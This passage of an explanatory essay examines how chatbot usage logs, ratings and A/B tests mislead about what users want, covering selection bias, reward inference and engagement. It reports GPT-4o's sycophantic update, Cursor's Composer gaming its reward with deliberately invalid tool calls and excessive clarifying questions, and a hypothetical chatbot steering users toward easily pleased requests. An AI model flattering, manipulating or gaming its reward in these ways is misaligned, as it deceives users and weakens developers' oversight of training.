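Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if services recorded how they made their decisions. The most useful addition would be the probability with which the service chose what it showed, saved at the time. The service could also save the options it considered but didn't show, the version of the router, and the reason for any switch. With such records, Chen and colleagues wouldn't have had to reconstruct which answers compar:IA's server could have replayed.

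But recording probabilities doesn't create overlap. Many routers follow a fixed rule, so every probability is either 0 or 1. If a router sends every request with a difficulty score above 0.7 to the larger model, saving the scores would at least let an analyst use regression discontinuity at that threshold.

Choosing the model at random for a small share of requests would make the logs more informative. If the service picked one of two models at random for 2% of requests, each model would get at least about 1% of each kind of request. In a log of a million requests, that is about 10,000 records per model, enough for a fairly precise average, although some users would get a worse answer than usual. *Agentic Routing* (2026) describes occasionally rerunning a sample of cases with another model to find those where the router chose a model that was too weak or needlessly expensive. But if users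 never see the second answer, a rerun can't show how they would have reacted to it.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking some users for a short reason for their choice and showing people two answers that differ in only one feature, such as length. A coder would then sometimes choose between a long and a short answer to the same question, so a difference in task could not explain the choice.

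## Whose preferences are missing from the logs?

Suppose four people need a wedding toast. The first never tries a chatbot because she has heard that they write badly in her language. The second tries one, gets a dull toast and doesn't come back. The third likes his toast, copies it and closes the page without rating it. The fourth complains at length, but has told the company not to use her chats. A study of how users feel about their toasts would include none of these four people's opinions.

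Each of the four disappeared at a different point. People decide whether to use a service, whether to stay and whether to give feedback, and then companies and researchers decide which records to keep. These four filters usually depend on what people want or how satisfied they are, so they create selection effects instead of removing people at random. The effects can pull in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. When unhappy users leave, those who remain are happier on average than everyone who tried the service. If the unhappy users who remain are quicker to give feedback than happy ones, the feedback will be more negative than the average user's opinion.

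### Twenty ratings from a thousand users

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 800 of them are satisfied. Only 1% of the satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 6% of the dissatisfied ones. The company gets 8 good ratings and 12 bad ones, so 40% of its users appear satisfied when 80% are. These numbers are invented, but the overall response rate of 2% is consistent with an estimate cited in *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) that 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback.

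The company doesn't know what the other 980 users thought. The share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 0.8% (8 in 1,000), if all 980 were dissatisfied, to 98.8% (988 in 1,000), if they were all satisfied.

Economists call such limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who began the formal study of them in 1989. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives them by splitting the population in two:

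*share satisfied = (share satisfied among raters × share who rate) + (share satisfied among silent users × share who are silent).*

In the example, this is 0.40 × 0.02 plus an unknown number × 0.98. The unknown number can be anything from 0 to 1, so the range is 98 percentage points wide, the same as the share of silent users. The range would be just as wide with a million users if only 2% of them left a rating. It would shrink to 50 points if half the users left one.

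Analysts often replace the range with a single figure by assuming that data are "missing at random", which here means that users who don't leave ratings are as satisfied as those who do. In the example, this assumption gives an estimate of 40%, half the true figure. Manski argues that the assumption is rarely credible when researchers have only observed people.

Wide bounds have never been popular. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried using bounds in the 1950s for surveys with missing answers but gave up because they were often too conservative. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the bounds.

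| Assumption about who rates | Share of users who could be satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% to 98.8% |
| Dissatisfied users are at least as likely to rate as satisfied users | 40% to 98.8% |
| They are also at most ten times as likely | 40% to 87% |
| They are exactly six times as likely | 80% |

We can tell that the last row is correct only because we know how the example works. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

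Even the assumption in the second row could be wrong. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) examined customer-service chats in which 84% of sessions ended without a rating. Of the ratings customers did leave, 45% were "very satisfied" and 14% "very dissatisfied". Happy customers may have been more willing to answer, or most customers may have been happy. About 68% of raters gave four or five stars. Without assumptions about the unrated sessions, the share of all sessions that would have received four or five stars could be anywhere from 11% to 95%.

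Sometimes the logs don't show the outcome for any user. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 conversations in which people got advice about buying something. In 49 of them, the user sent no relevant message afterwards. In the other 18, no user said they had bought anything or given up the idea. The paper stresses that this doesn't mean nobody bought anything.

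### What a correction needs

James Heckman developed a correction that gives a single estimate by modeling both whether people respond and what they would say. The same unrecorded cause can affect both. For example, a wasted afternoon can make a user both dissatisfied and determined to say so.

The analyst uses the records of all users, including those who left no rating, to estimate how likely each person was to leave one. Someone who was unlikely to leave a rating but did so anyway probably had a strong reason that the logs don't record. The analyst then estimates how satisfaction varies with the strength of that reason, and uses this to estimate what ratings people without such a reason would have given.

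To do this reliably, the analyst needs an instrument that changes whether people rate but not how satisfied they are. Suppose the company picks another 1,000 users at random and shows them a pop-up asking for a rating. Now 20% of satisfied users and 40% of dissatisfied users respond, which gives 160 good ratings and 80 bad ones, so raters look 67% satisfied instead of 40%. Because the users were picked at random, both groups should be equally satisfied overall. The rise therefore suggests that people who need prompting are happier than those who rate unprompted, and that people who ignore even a pop-up may be happier still.

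Heckman's method usually assumes that the unrecorded influences follow bell curves. Under that assumption, it gives an estimate from the two groups that about 86% of users are satisfied. This is much closer to the truth than 40% or 67%, but still 6 points too high, because the response rates in the example don't come from a bell curve. The company couldn't detect this error from the ratings it has. Without that assumption, the pop-up group narrows the bounds only to 16–92%. The pop-up would also be a poor instrument if it annoyed people enough to lower their ratings.

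Another approach is to start from assumptions about how people use rating buttons. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, point out that the log shows only the number of ratings on each topic and the share that are positive. Those two numbers can't determine three unknowns: how many users are satisfied, how often satisfied users rate, and how often dissatisfied users rate. They therefore assume that about 7% of satisfied users rate and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with a wide margin around both numbers.

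They tested this with simulated ratings of AI answers that already had quality scores. The true share of good answers was 62.5%, but the estimate from the raw ratings was 26%. Their method estimated 55%, with a range of 38–72%, while versions without the extra knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points. However, the simulated satisfied users rated 7% of the time on average, so one of the assumptions was correct from the start.

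A real company would have to set these numbers itself. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating how much more likely dissatisfied users are to rate from the ratio of bad ratings to good ones. In our example that ratio is 12 to 8, but if dissatisfied users were 1.5 times as likely to rate, the share of satisfied users would have to be 50%. This method always gives 50%, because it assumes that half the users are satisfied. The wide margins allow for some error, but they don't remove the bias towards 50%.

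### Feedback inside conversations

People who ignore rating buttons may still say what they think in the chat. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examined 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS and labelled every user message after the first. In the WildChat conversations, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of the feedback was negative, such as corrections or rephrased requests, and praise was rare.

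Users' follow-up messages provide far more feedback than buttons do, but only from people who keep typing. Chen and colleagues found that WildChat users sent another message after only 39% of replies. In the other cases, users may have got what they needed or given up.

Large logs also need a program to find the feedback. When the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 labeled the user as dissatisfied in 12% of 88,920 WildChat conversations and satisfied in 5%, which leaves about 83% with neither label. Even if every label is right, the share of conversations that satisfied the user could be anywhere from 5% to 88%.

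Praise meant different things in the two datasets. WildChat users tended to praise good answers to specific, demanding requests. On LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to make the model break its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it. Training a model to earn more praise from those users might make it less safe. Refusals accounted for little of the negative feedback, since they made up less than 3% of responses.

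The researchers then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on the results. With WildChat data, one small model scored 6.9 out of 10 on a set of short questions when the rewrites were made with the complaints, compared with 6.4 without them. On longer, harder requests, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them, compared with 26.0 before training. Wang and colleagues had more success using the disliked answers only as examples of what to avoid, and their two models gained about 3 points each on the same harder test.

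Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such mixed results come from how researchers measure success. They asked two models to revise answers that real users had criticised. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time when it saw the criticism and 70% when it didn't. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. They then showed both revisions to an AI judge that hadn't seen the criticism. When only the larger model's feedback-based revision had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time.

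An AI model also decided whether each problem was fixed, and on the real conversations its decisions agreed only weakly with a person's. The evidence is better for errors that the researchers had planted, because people and the model mostly agreed on what counted as fixed. For those errors, the judge picked the corrected answer 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. These results suggest that if a company asked an AI model to guess the opinions of silent users, the guesses would miss some of what those users would have said.

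### Thanks for a failure

Feedback can also mislead because people are polite. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied a small language model that shopped for simulated customers by day. A second model used the customers' reactions to select the attempts they seemed to like, and the first model trained on those attempts each night.

Some customers gave up politely. One wanted loafers, got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. The second model treated this as full approval. In three of five trials, the shopping model trained on one to three such failures on the first night. It largely stopped buying anything, and its score fell from about 13 out of 100 to 3 or less and never recovered. In the other two trials, its score reached 55 and 57.

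Kongsilp then built a stricter reader that first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1% of polite give-ups and complaints for success, down from 16%. But it also recognised only 59% of real acceptances, down from 70%, so the shopping model had only about two attempts a day to learn from. Four of the five new trials scored 53–60 after two weeks, then fell to 9–22 by day 60, and the cause remains unclear.

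A better reader can't help when users don't know the outcome. In a simulated customer-service task, customers couldn't see whether the assistant had changed their booking correctly, and they often thanked it sincerely when it hadn't. About 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures.

All the customers were simulated, so the study can't measure how often real people give up politely. But it shows that a few misread reactions can strongly affect a system that learns from reactions, at least when the model is small and has little else to learn from.

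### Users who leave

Someone who has stopped using a service can't rate it or complain in a chat. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how bad answers affect who comes back, using logs from Apple. They took one request from each of about 14,000 voice-assistant users in August 2021, and human reviewers judged about 80% of the responses helpful.

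The researchers compared people who got helpful responses with people who got unhelpful ones, adjusting for the device, the request, the time of day and each person's earlier activity. A day later, users who got an unhelpful response were 3.2 percentage points less likely to have used the assistant again. The gap narrowed and was no longer clear after about a week. The estimate assumes that the adjustments covered every confounder. It could be too large if, for example, people who were only testing the assistant for fun asked odder questions and had less reason to return.

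If dissatisfied users leave, a survey of current users will overstate satisfaction. In an example from Xiu and colleagues, 60% of users are satisfied and all of them return, but only 70% of the dissatisfied users do. Out of 1,000 users, 600 satisfied and 280 dissatisfied people remain, so a survey would put satisfaction at 68%. The example assumes a 30-point difference in return rates, but the largest difference measured in the study was 3.2 points, which would give a survey result of 61%. The distortion could still become large if users have many bad experiences over several months.

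People who stay may also stop asking for things. In a separate six-month sample of 5,000 users, newcomers' requests were at first 30% more unusual than other users', measured by how well a language model could predict the wording. This difference gradually disappeared. Newcomers who soon left had made more unusual requests than those who stayed, and the assistant was nearly three times as likely to handle unusual requests badly. Xiu and colleagues conclude that some people left while others learned to ask only for what worked.

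An assistant's success rate can therefore rise even if the assistant doesn't improve. The log will also contain fewer and fewer examples of what people wanted but couldn't get. The researchers recommend surveying people from a list of everyone who has used the service and giving extra weight to newcomers' early requests.

### Records that nobody keeps

Even when people do react, researchers may remove their feedback from the data. Before testing whether feedback helps, Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped comments that wouldn't apply to everyone with the same question, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. This removed about half the feedback. The filter makes sense for improving a model for everyone, but a study of what different people want would need those comments.

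Unusual requests are easy to lose too. Morandi and Viswanathan grouped requests by topic and discarded those that didn't fit a group, which made up 49% of their data. Companies also discard records, as the makers of the coding assistant Cursor did with some of their training examples. Xiu and colleagues could use only the records of people who had agreed to data collection. People who refuse may care more about privacy and may use the assistant for different things.

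### Who visits a voting site?

The people in a public dataset aren't a random sample of chatbot users. WildChat's users had to share their chats, so people with confidential work had a good reason not to take part. The LMSYS conversations came from LMArena, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* notes that they are shorter than WildChat's and contain more odd, ill-defined tasks.

If we know how a site's visitors differ from users at large, we can reweight their votes. Suppose 70% of the votes on a site are about coding, but coding makes up only 10% of what people ask chatbots elsewhere. Model A wins 60% of the coding votes and 45% of the others. It leads with 55.5% of all votes on the site, but loses with 46.5% once we reweight the votes to match the mix of tasks elsewhere. Caoui adjusted the mix of prompts on LMArena in this way. The adjustment assumes that people who bring a task to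 a voting site judge the answers as other people with the same task would.

Adjusting for the voters themselves is harder, because they are anonymous. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) could divide LMArena's voters only by the language of their prompts. Petrova found that age is the main demographic divide in people's preferences, so dividing by language probably misses a lot. If most voters are young, the site's ranking may be wrong for older people, and nobody can check this from the votes.

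Petrova avoided the problem by recruiting 23,404 people through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in studies. They came from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Researchers can compare these groups, but everyone lived in Britain or the United States and had signed up for paid online studies. They were also paid to have the conversations, so they had less at stake than someone who needs to use the AI's answer.

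A site's visitors also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses LMArena's votes to study whether people's standards are rising, since visitors judged many of the same unchanged models over many months. If an unchanged model starts to get worse verdicts, the same visitors may have become harder to please, or more demanding people may have joined the site. These explanations are difficult to tell apart without following individual voters.

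## What goes wrong when recorded choices are treated as goals?

A man shows a chatbot a wedding toast he has written. The chatbot calls it brilliant, and he presses thumbs-up. He may have wanted praise, or he may have wanted to know whether the toast was any good and believed a wrong answer. The log would look the same in both cases, even if it included every user and the analyst had accounted for every confounder.

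### Mistakes that look like wishes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) treats behaviour as the result of a reward, which is what a person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's habits, biases and mistakes. We see only the behaviour. Suppose a woman regenerates every flawed draft of a toast and keeps every good one. At least four combinations of reward and planner fit what she does.

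| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Good toasts | She does whatever gets her the most of what she wants |
| Flawed toasts | She does whatever gets her the least of what she wants |
| Nothing | She has a fixed habit of regenerating flawed toasts and keeping good ones |
| To press the buttons in exactly this pattern | She does whatever is most rewarding right now |

Any reward can fit any behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Changing conditions can narrow down the goals of people who choose well, but it doesn't solve this problem. Someone who wants flawed toasts and always chooses what is worst for her own goal will react to every price change and model update exactly as someone who wants good toasts and chooses well, because her reversed goal and reversed choices cancel out.

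Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, a rule called Occam's razor. This rule gives us little reason to prefer the first row, because the third and fourth explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Any reward and planner that fit the behaviour can generate it when we run the planner on the reward, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. We can build the third and fourth explanations by adding a few lines to that program, so the first can't be much shorter than they are.

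A realistic explanation would also have to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that only reproduces what people paid doesn't have to classify this effect as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the realistic explanation to be longer than the silly ones.

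This last step is the weakest, and they present it as a conjecture. A long explanation can still be the shortest way to generate what someone does, just as the laws of physics may be the shortest way to generate a very complicated world. Simplicity would then favour the realistic explanation, though perhaps by only a few lines of code. It still wouldn't rule out the second row of the table, which we get from the first by negating both the reward and the planner. The second program is almost the same length as the first, but it would lead the company to write worse toasts instead of better ones.

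All four explanations predict the same button presses, so the differences between them don't affect forecasts. They matter when a company wants to give people what they want, including when people choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst has to add "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, which can't come from observation alone. We make such assumptions all the time, for instance that a man who trips on the stairs didn't want to fall.

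### How accurate do the assumptions have to be?

One could object that nobody seriously thinks people pursue the opposite of what they want. Analysts who use the softmax rule already assume that people mostly choose what is better for them and sometimes make random mistakes. They could accept the ambiguity if a roughly correct assumption about mistakes led to a roughly correct estimate of the reward.

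Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examined how much wrong assumptions about people's behaviour affect the inferred reward. They first proved that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, any set of recorded actions could lead an analyst to infer a badly wrong reward, even if people behave almost exactly as the analyst assumes. But the proof uses a person whose behaviour departs from the assumption at exactly the recorded actions and not at nearly identical ones, which is hard to imagine in practice.

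Their second result excludes such people. Roughly, it assumes that raising the reward for an option never makes someone less likely to choose it. If you already prefer chocolate to vanilla, for example, making the chocolate better shouldn't make you switch to vanilla. Then

*expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × (average gap between assumed and actual behaviour),*

where *c* measures how sharply the probabilities of people's choices depend on the reward. A better account of human error therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error in the reward. In tests with simulated biases and with recordings of people playing a moon-landing game, small errors in the assumptions didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

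The guarantee is weak when *c* is small, as it is when people's choices are nearly unanimous. Suppose an analyst's assumptions lead to an error of one percentage point in the share of users who pick the better of two answers. Under the logit formula, the resulting error in the utility difference is 0.04 if the true share is 51% and the analyst uses 50%, but 0.70 if the true share is 99% and the analyst uses 98%.

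Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the assumed behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, whose guarantee covers only cases that meet their conditions, including that the data would identify the reward if the assumptions were right. A usage log may well not meet those conditions.

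Real mistakes also tend to follow a pattern, unlike the random slips in the softmax rule. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that some biases make goals easier to infer, provided the analyst knows which bias is present. Treating every bias as random noise made the inferences far worse than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. An analyst who assumes that she can see both will conclude that the distant reward isn't much better.

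Many chatbot users are also still learning what the tool can do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if we assume only that people gradually learn to choose well, we can infer from their behaviour their favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing about how they rank the others.

*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) cites research showing that response times can, under some conditions, separate preference from noise where choices alone can't. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Logs often contain response times, but the time before a chatbot user clicks also includes reading the answer and possibly doing something unrelated.

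### Using it more and liking it less

A party guest may empty a bowl of crisps while hoping the host will take it away. Kleinberg and colleagues model this very common kind of mistake in someone looking through posts or videos. The person has an impulsive self, which continues to the next item if the last one was tempting, and a considered self, which thinks about whether the time is well spent.

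After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Until then, each item is worth *v* on average, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. The impulsive self takes the next item with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. On average,

*items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p),*

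*considered benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p).*

In each formula, the first part covers the items the person wanted and the second covers the items they viewed after they had had enough. If *q* is 0.75, *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, moreishness has these effects:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Considered benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

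Above 0.8 the benefit would be negative, so the considered self, which decides whether to visit at all, would stay away. If a company kept making its content more tempting, use would double and then suddenly drop to zero.

But use can also increase because the person is benefiting more. If the content held their considered interest for longer, so that *q* rose to 0.8 while *p* stayed at zero, they would view 5 items instead of 4 and their benefit would rise from 4 to 5. The company would see the same increase in use as when moreishness rose to 0.5 and the benefit fell to 3, so it couldn't tell from the length of the visits which had happened.

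Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising use is nearly as good as maximising benefit if no content is very moreish (low *p*) and all of it is about equally valuable (similar *v*). Suppose *p* is never above 0.05, *v* is always within 0.05 of 2, and people would view 4 items of the content that is best for them. By the paper's formula, if a company picks the content people use most, each person loses at most about 0.5 of a benefit of roughly 4.

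The second condition matters even when people aren't acting on impulse. People may spend longer on something because they take longer to get what they came for, as when they have to watch a series of instructional videos when one short video would have done. A chatbot that needs five messages to fix a spreadsheet will have longer conversations than one that needs a single message.

The companion app Chai improved user retention less when it aimed for longer conversations than when it avoided replies that people would regenerate. Impulsive messages may explain the smaller gain, though worse replies could also explain it.

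We can't use the model to determine which self is the real one. Kleinberg and colleagues side with the considered self, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Most people would accept that assumption for crisps, but it is more debatable for someone who enjoys talking to a flattering chatbot.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI faced this question in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, excessively flattering. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

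OpenAI trains its models to produce answers that score well on several reward signals, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Since the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the buttons.

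Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test. Their button presses, choices between pairs of answers and amount of ChatGPT use suggested that they liked it. The model also did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, but none of these measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite their impressions because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

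The A/B test was probably sound as an experiment. If OpenAI drew the groups at random, confounding can't explain why users preferred the new model. OpenAI's mistake was to treat what users liked during the test as what was good for them. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

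The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o using people's choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way did no better on internal tests of areas such as science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the method for later updates because the model was so popular, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, also citing the Journal, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called for "better use of user signals". Futurism takes this to mean more engagement at the risk of more flattery, but the phrase could also mean interpreting the signals more carefully.

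When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, perhaps 100,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). Some were attached to it and protested that its successor didn't understand them in the same way. Their daily use is consistent with two explanations: they may have found something valuable that most people overlooked, or they may have struggled to stop using a model they would rather have used less.

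### Training on programmers' reactions

Programming seems a safer place to learn from behaviour, because code that doesn't work is hard to like. The company Cursor trains two coding models on its users' reactions. One of them, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next and offers to do it. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company describes a simplified version of the reward. The model gets 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for making a suggestion is

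*0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25,*

so the model does best by staying silent whenever the chance is below 25%. This threshold reflects a judgement that one useful suggestion makes up for three useless ones. Cursor had to supply that judgement, since acceptances and rejections alone don't show how annoying a useless suggestion is.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers used to accept 300 out of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now see 790 and accept about 303. Accepted suggestions would hardly change in number, while rejected ones would fall from 700 to 487. Programmers probably liked being interrupted less, but the figures don't show that the model became much better at writing code.

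Cursor's other model, Composer, carries out larger tasks on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects users' reactions, retrains the model, tests it and releases the new version in about five hours. In an A/B test, programmers kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the improvement.

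Composer also learned ways to raise its reward without helping users. To read a file or run a command, it must issue a correctly formatted instruction, known as a tool call. Cursor originally discarded records with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failure. If success earned 1 and failure −1, for example, a task with a 20% chance of success would earn −0.6 on average, and an invalid call would raise this to 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

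The other trick was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. It began to avoid risky edits by asking the programmer clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to limit the questions, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

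Tab is supposed to do something very similar. It stays silent when it is likely to be wrong, because silence gets a reward of 0 and a bad suggestion gets less. Whether this is good behaviour depends on what the programmer wanted, which the reward left out. It is good in a tool that interrupts people but bad in one they have asked to do a job.

### Do users expose the tricks?

Cursor argues that such tricks are less likely to go unnoticed when real people use the model. In a simulated test, a trick just raises the model's score. Real programmers are trying to get something done and notice when it doesn't happen, so each trick becomes a kind of bug report. Cursor adds that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model with a higher reward is better by definition.

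The GPT-4o episode shows that users' reactions can fail to expose a problem. Programmers notice a broken tool call because they don't get the code they asked for, but flattery pleases users, so their reactions in the A/B test supported the release.

OpenAI recognised the flattery problem within days of the full release, partly from user feedback, so Cursor could reply that users did expose it. But that was after the model had reached everyone, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the numbers it had been optimising would have been enough to reveal the problem.

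Composer's own history also gives the argument only partial support. Cursor says it caught the excessive questions through monitoring, and doesn't say that complaints revealed them. To recognize the problem, someone had to know that a coding assistant should keep editing code. Users' reactions also come too early to reveal some problems. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a programmer may keep code with a security flaw that nobody will find until next year. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as models take on longer tasks, because people will judge finished work instead of single edits.

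So the argument is strongest when users can quickly tell that an answer has failed. It is weakest when they ask for advice or comfort, because they may not find out for months, if ever, whether the answer was good.

### When a model shapes its own evidence

Training a model on users' behaviour changes the behaviour the company records next. If Tab learns that programmers reject its suggestions in a certain language, it will stop making them. The log will then contain no new reactions to suggestions in that language, even if the model has since become good at it. To keep learning, the model has to make some suggestions it predicts people will reject.

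This loop is very tight in Cursor's training method, which adjusts the model using users' reactions to its own suggestions. The calculation is valid only if those suggestions came from the current version, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions after each update. For Tab, this takes one and a half to two hours.

The mix of users can change too. Suppose 600 of a chatbot's users want frank answers and 400 want praise, but most of the ratings come from people who want praise, so the company trains the model to praise users. If a fifth of the remaining users who want frank answers then leave each month, 384 of them will be left after two months, compared with 400 who want praise. A survey of all current users would now support the company's decision, although most of the original users wanted frank answers.

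A model could even increase its reward by making people choose worse. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation roughly as pushing people into situations where their actions serve their own goals very badly. A chatbot trained on thumbs-ups might learn to encourage people to ask for opinions on their poems instead of help with their tax returns, because it is easier to please them about a poem.

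Treating recorded choices as goals makes the log less useful to outside analysts. If a company retrains its model because users have been complaining, the update is no longer a natural experiment, since complaints might have fallen anyway. If the company trains the model to make people keep its edits, a rise in the number of edits kept is no longer independent evidence that the model has improved. The company needs some measure of success that it doesn't use in training.

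### Learning from old experiments

One such measure is long-term behavior, such as whether people are still subscribers after a year. But a company that releases a model every few weeks can't wait a year for each decision, so it wants to know which early signals predict lasting benefit. The simplest approach is to check whether people who give more thumbs-ups stay longer. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, explain why this can go wrong. On a streaming service, people with a lot of free time both watch more and are more likely to keep their subscriptions, so the correlation exaggerates how much extra watching would increase retention.

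A change can raise early use but still reduce the number of people who stay. This would happen if it greatly increased use among loyal customers while slightly putting off people who were already thinking of leaving.

Bibaut and colleagues, who work at Netflix, avoid this problem by using the company's past A/B tests as instruments. Suppose one old test raised the thumbs-up rate by 4 points, left the share of solved problems unchanged, and lowered the share of people still subscribed a year later by 0.4 points. Another raised thumbs-ups by 1 point, solved problems by 2 points and subscriptions by 0.9 points. If the effects add up, each extra point of thumbs-ups costs 0.1 points of subscriptions, and each extra point of solved problems adds 0.5. The company can then predict that a new model which raises thumbs-ups by 6 points and solved problems by 1 point will lower subscriptions by 0.1 points.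 (These numbers are invented.)

In practice the company has many tests, most with small effects. One group may by chance contain more people with free time, which raises both its early use and its later subscriptions. This brings the original bias back, and adding more tests of the same size doesn't remove it. Bibaut and colleagues therefore split the people in each test into two halves and measure the prediction error in each half separately. They multiply the two errors, average the products over all the tests, and choose the prediction rule that minimizes this average. A chance surplus of people with free time in one half is unrelated to the other half, so these chance differences cancel out across many tests.

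The basic method assumes that a change affects subscriptions only through the recorded signals, though Bibaut and colleagues show how to relax this assumption if some signals reflect the unrecorded influences. It also assumes that signals and subscriptions are related in the same way in the new test as in the old ones. OpenAI could have used the method to spot the flattery problem in advance only if earlier tests had varied how flattering models were and some recorded signal had reflected this.

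Subscriptions don't measure wellbeing either. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people keep coming back as long as their considered benefit is above zero. The person in the example who views 7 items still subscribes, though their benefit has fallen from 4 to 1.

### Asking people afterwards

A company can also ask people later, when the impulse has passed. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they wanted to spend on the service and comparing this with how long they spent. In their model, someone who wanted 4 items and viewed 5 had one unwanted item. The average number of unwanted items is *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is moreishness, so one unwanted item implies a moreishness of about 0.5. They warn against trying to minimise unwanted use, because the easiest way to do so is to drive everyone away.

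Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest checking whether people are happier after long visits than after short ones. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish. Companies get far fewer survey answers than clicks, so they would use the answers to decide how far to trust the clicks, rather than train on the answers directly. This seems sensible for chatbots too, though the people who answer may differ from those who don't. A user who mistakenly believes his wedding toast is brilliant will also give the wrong answer in a survey, at least until he has given the toast.

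### Learning from what people say was wrong

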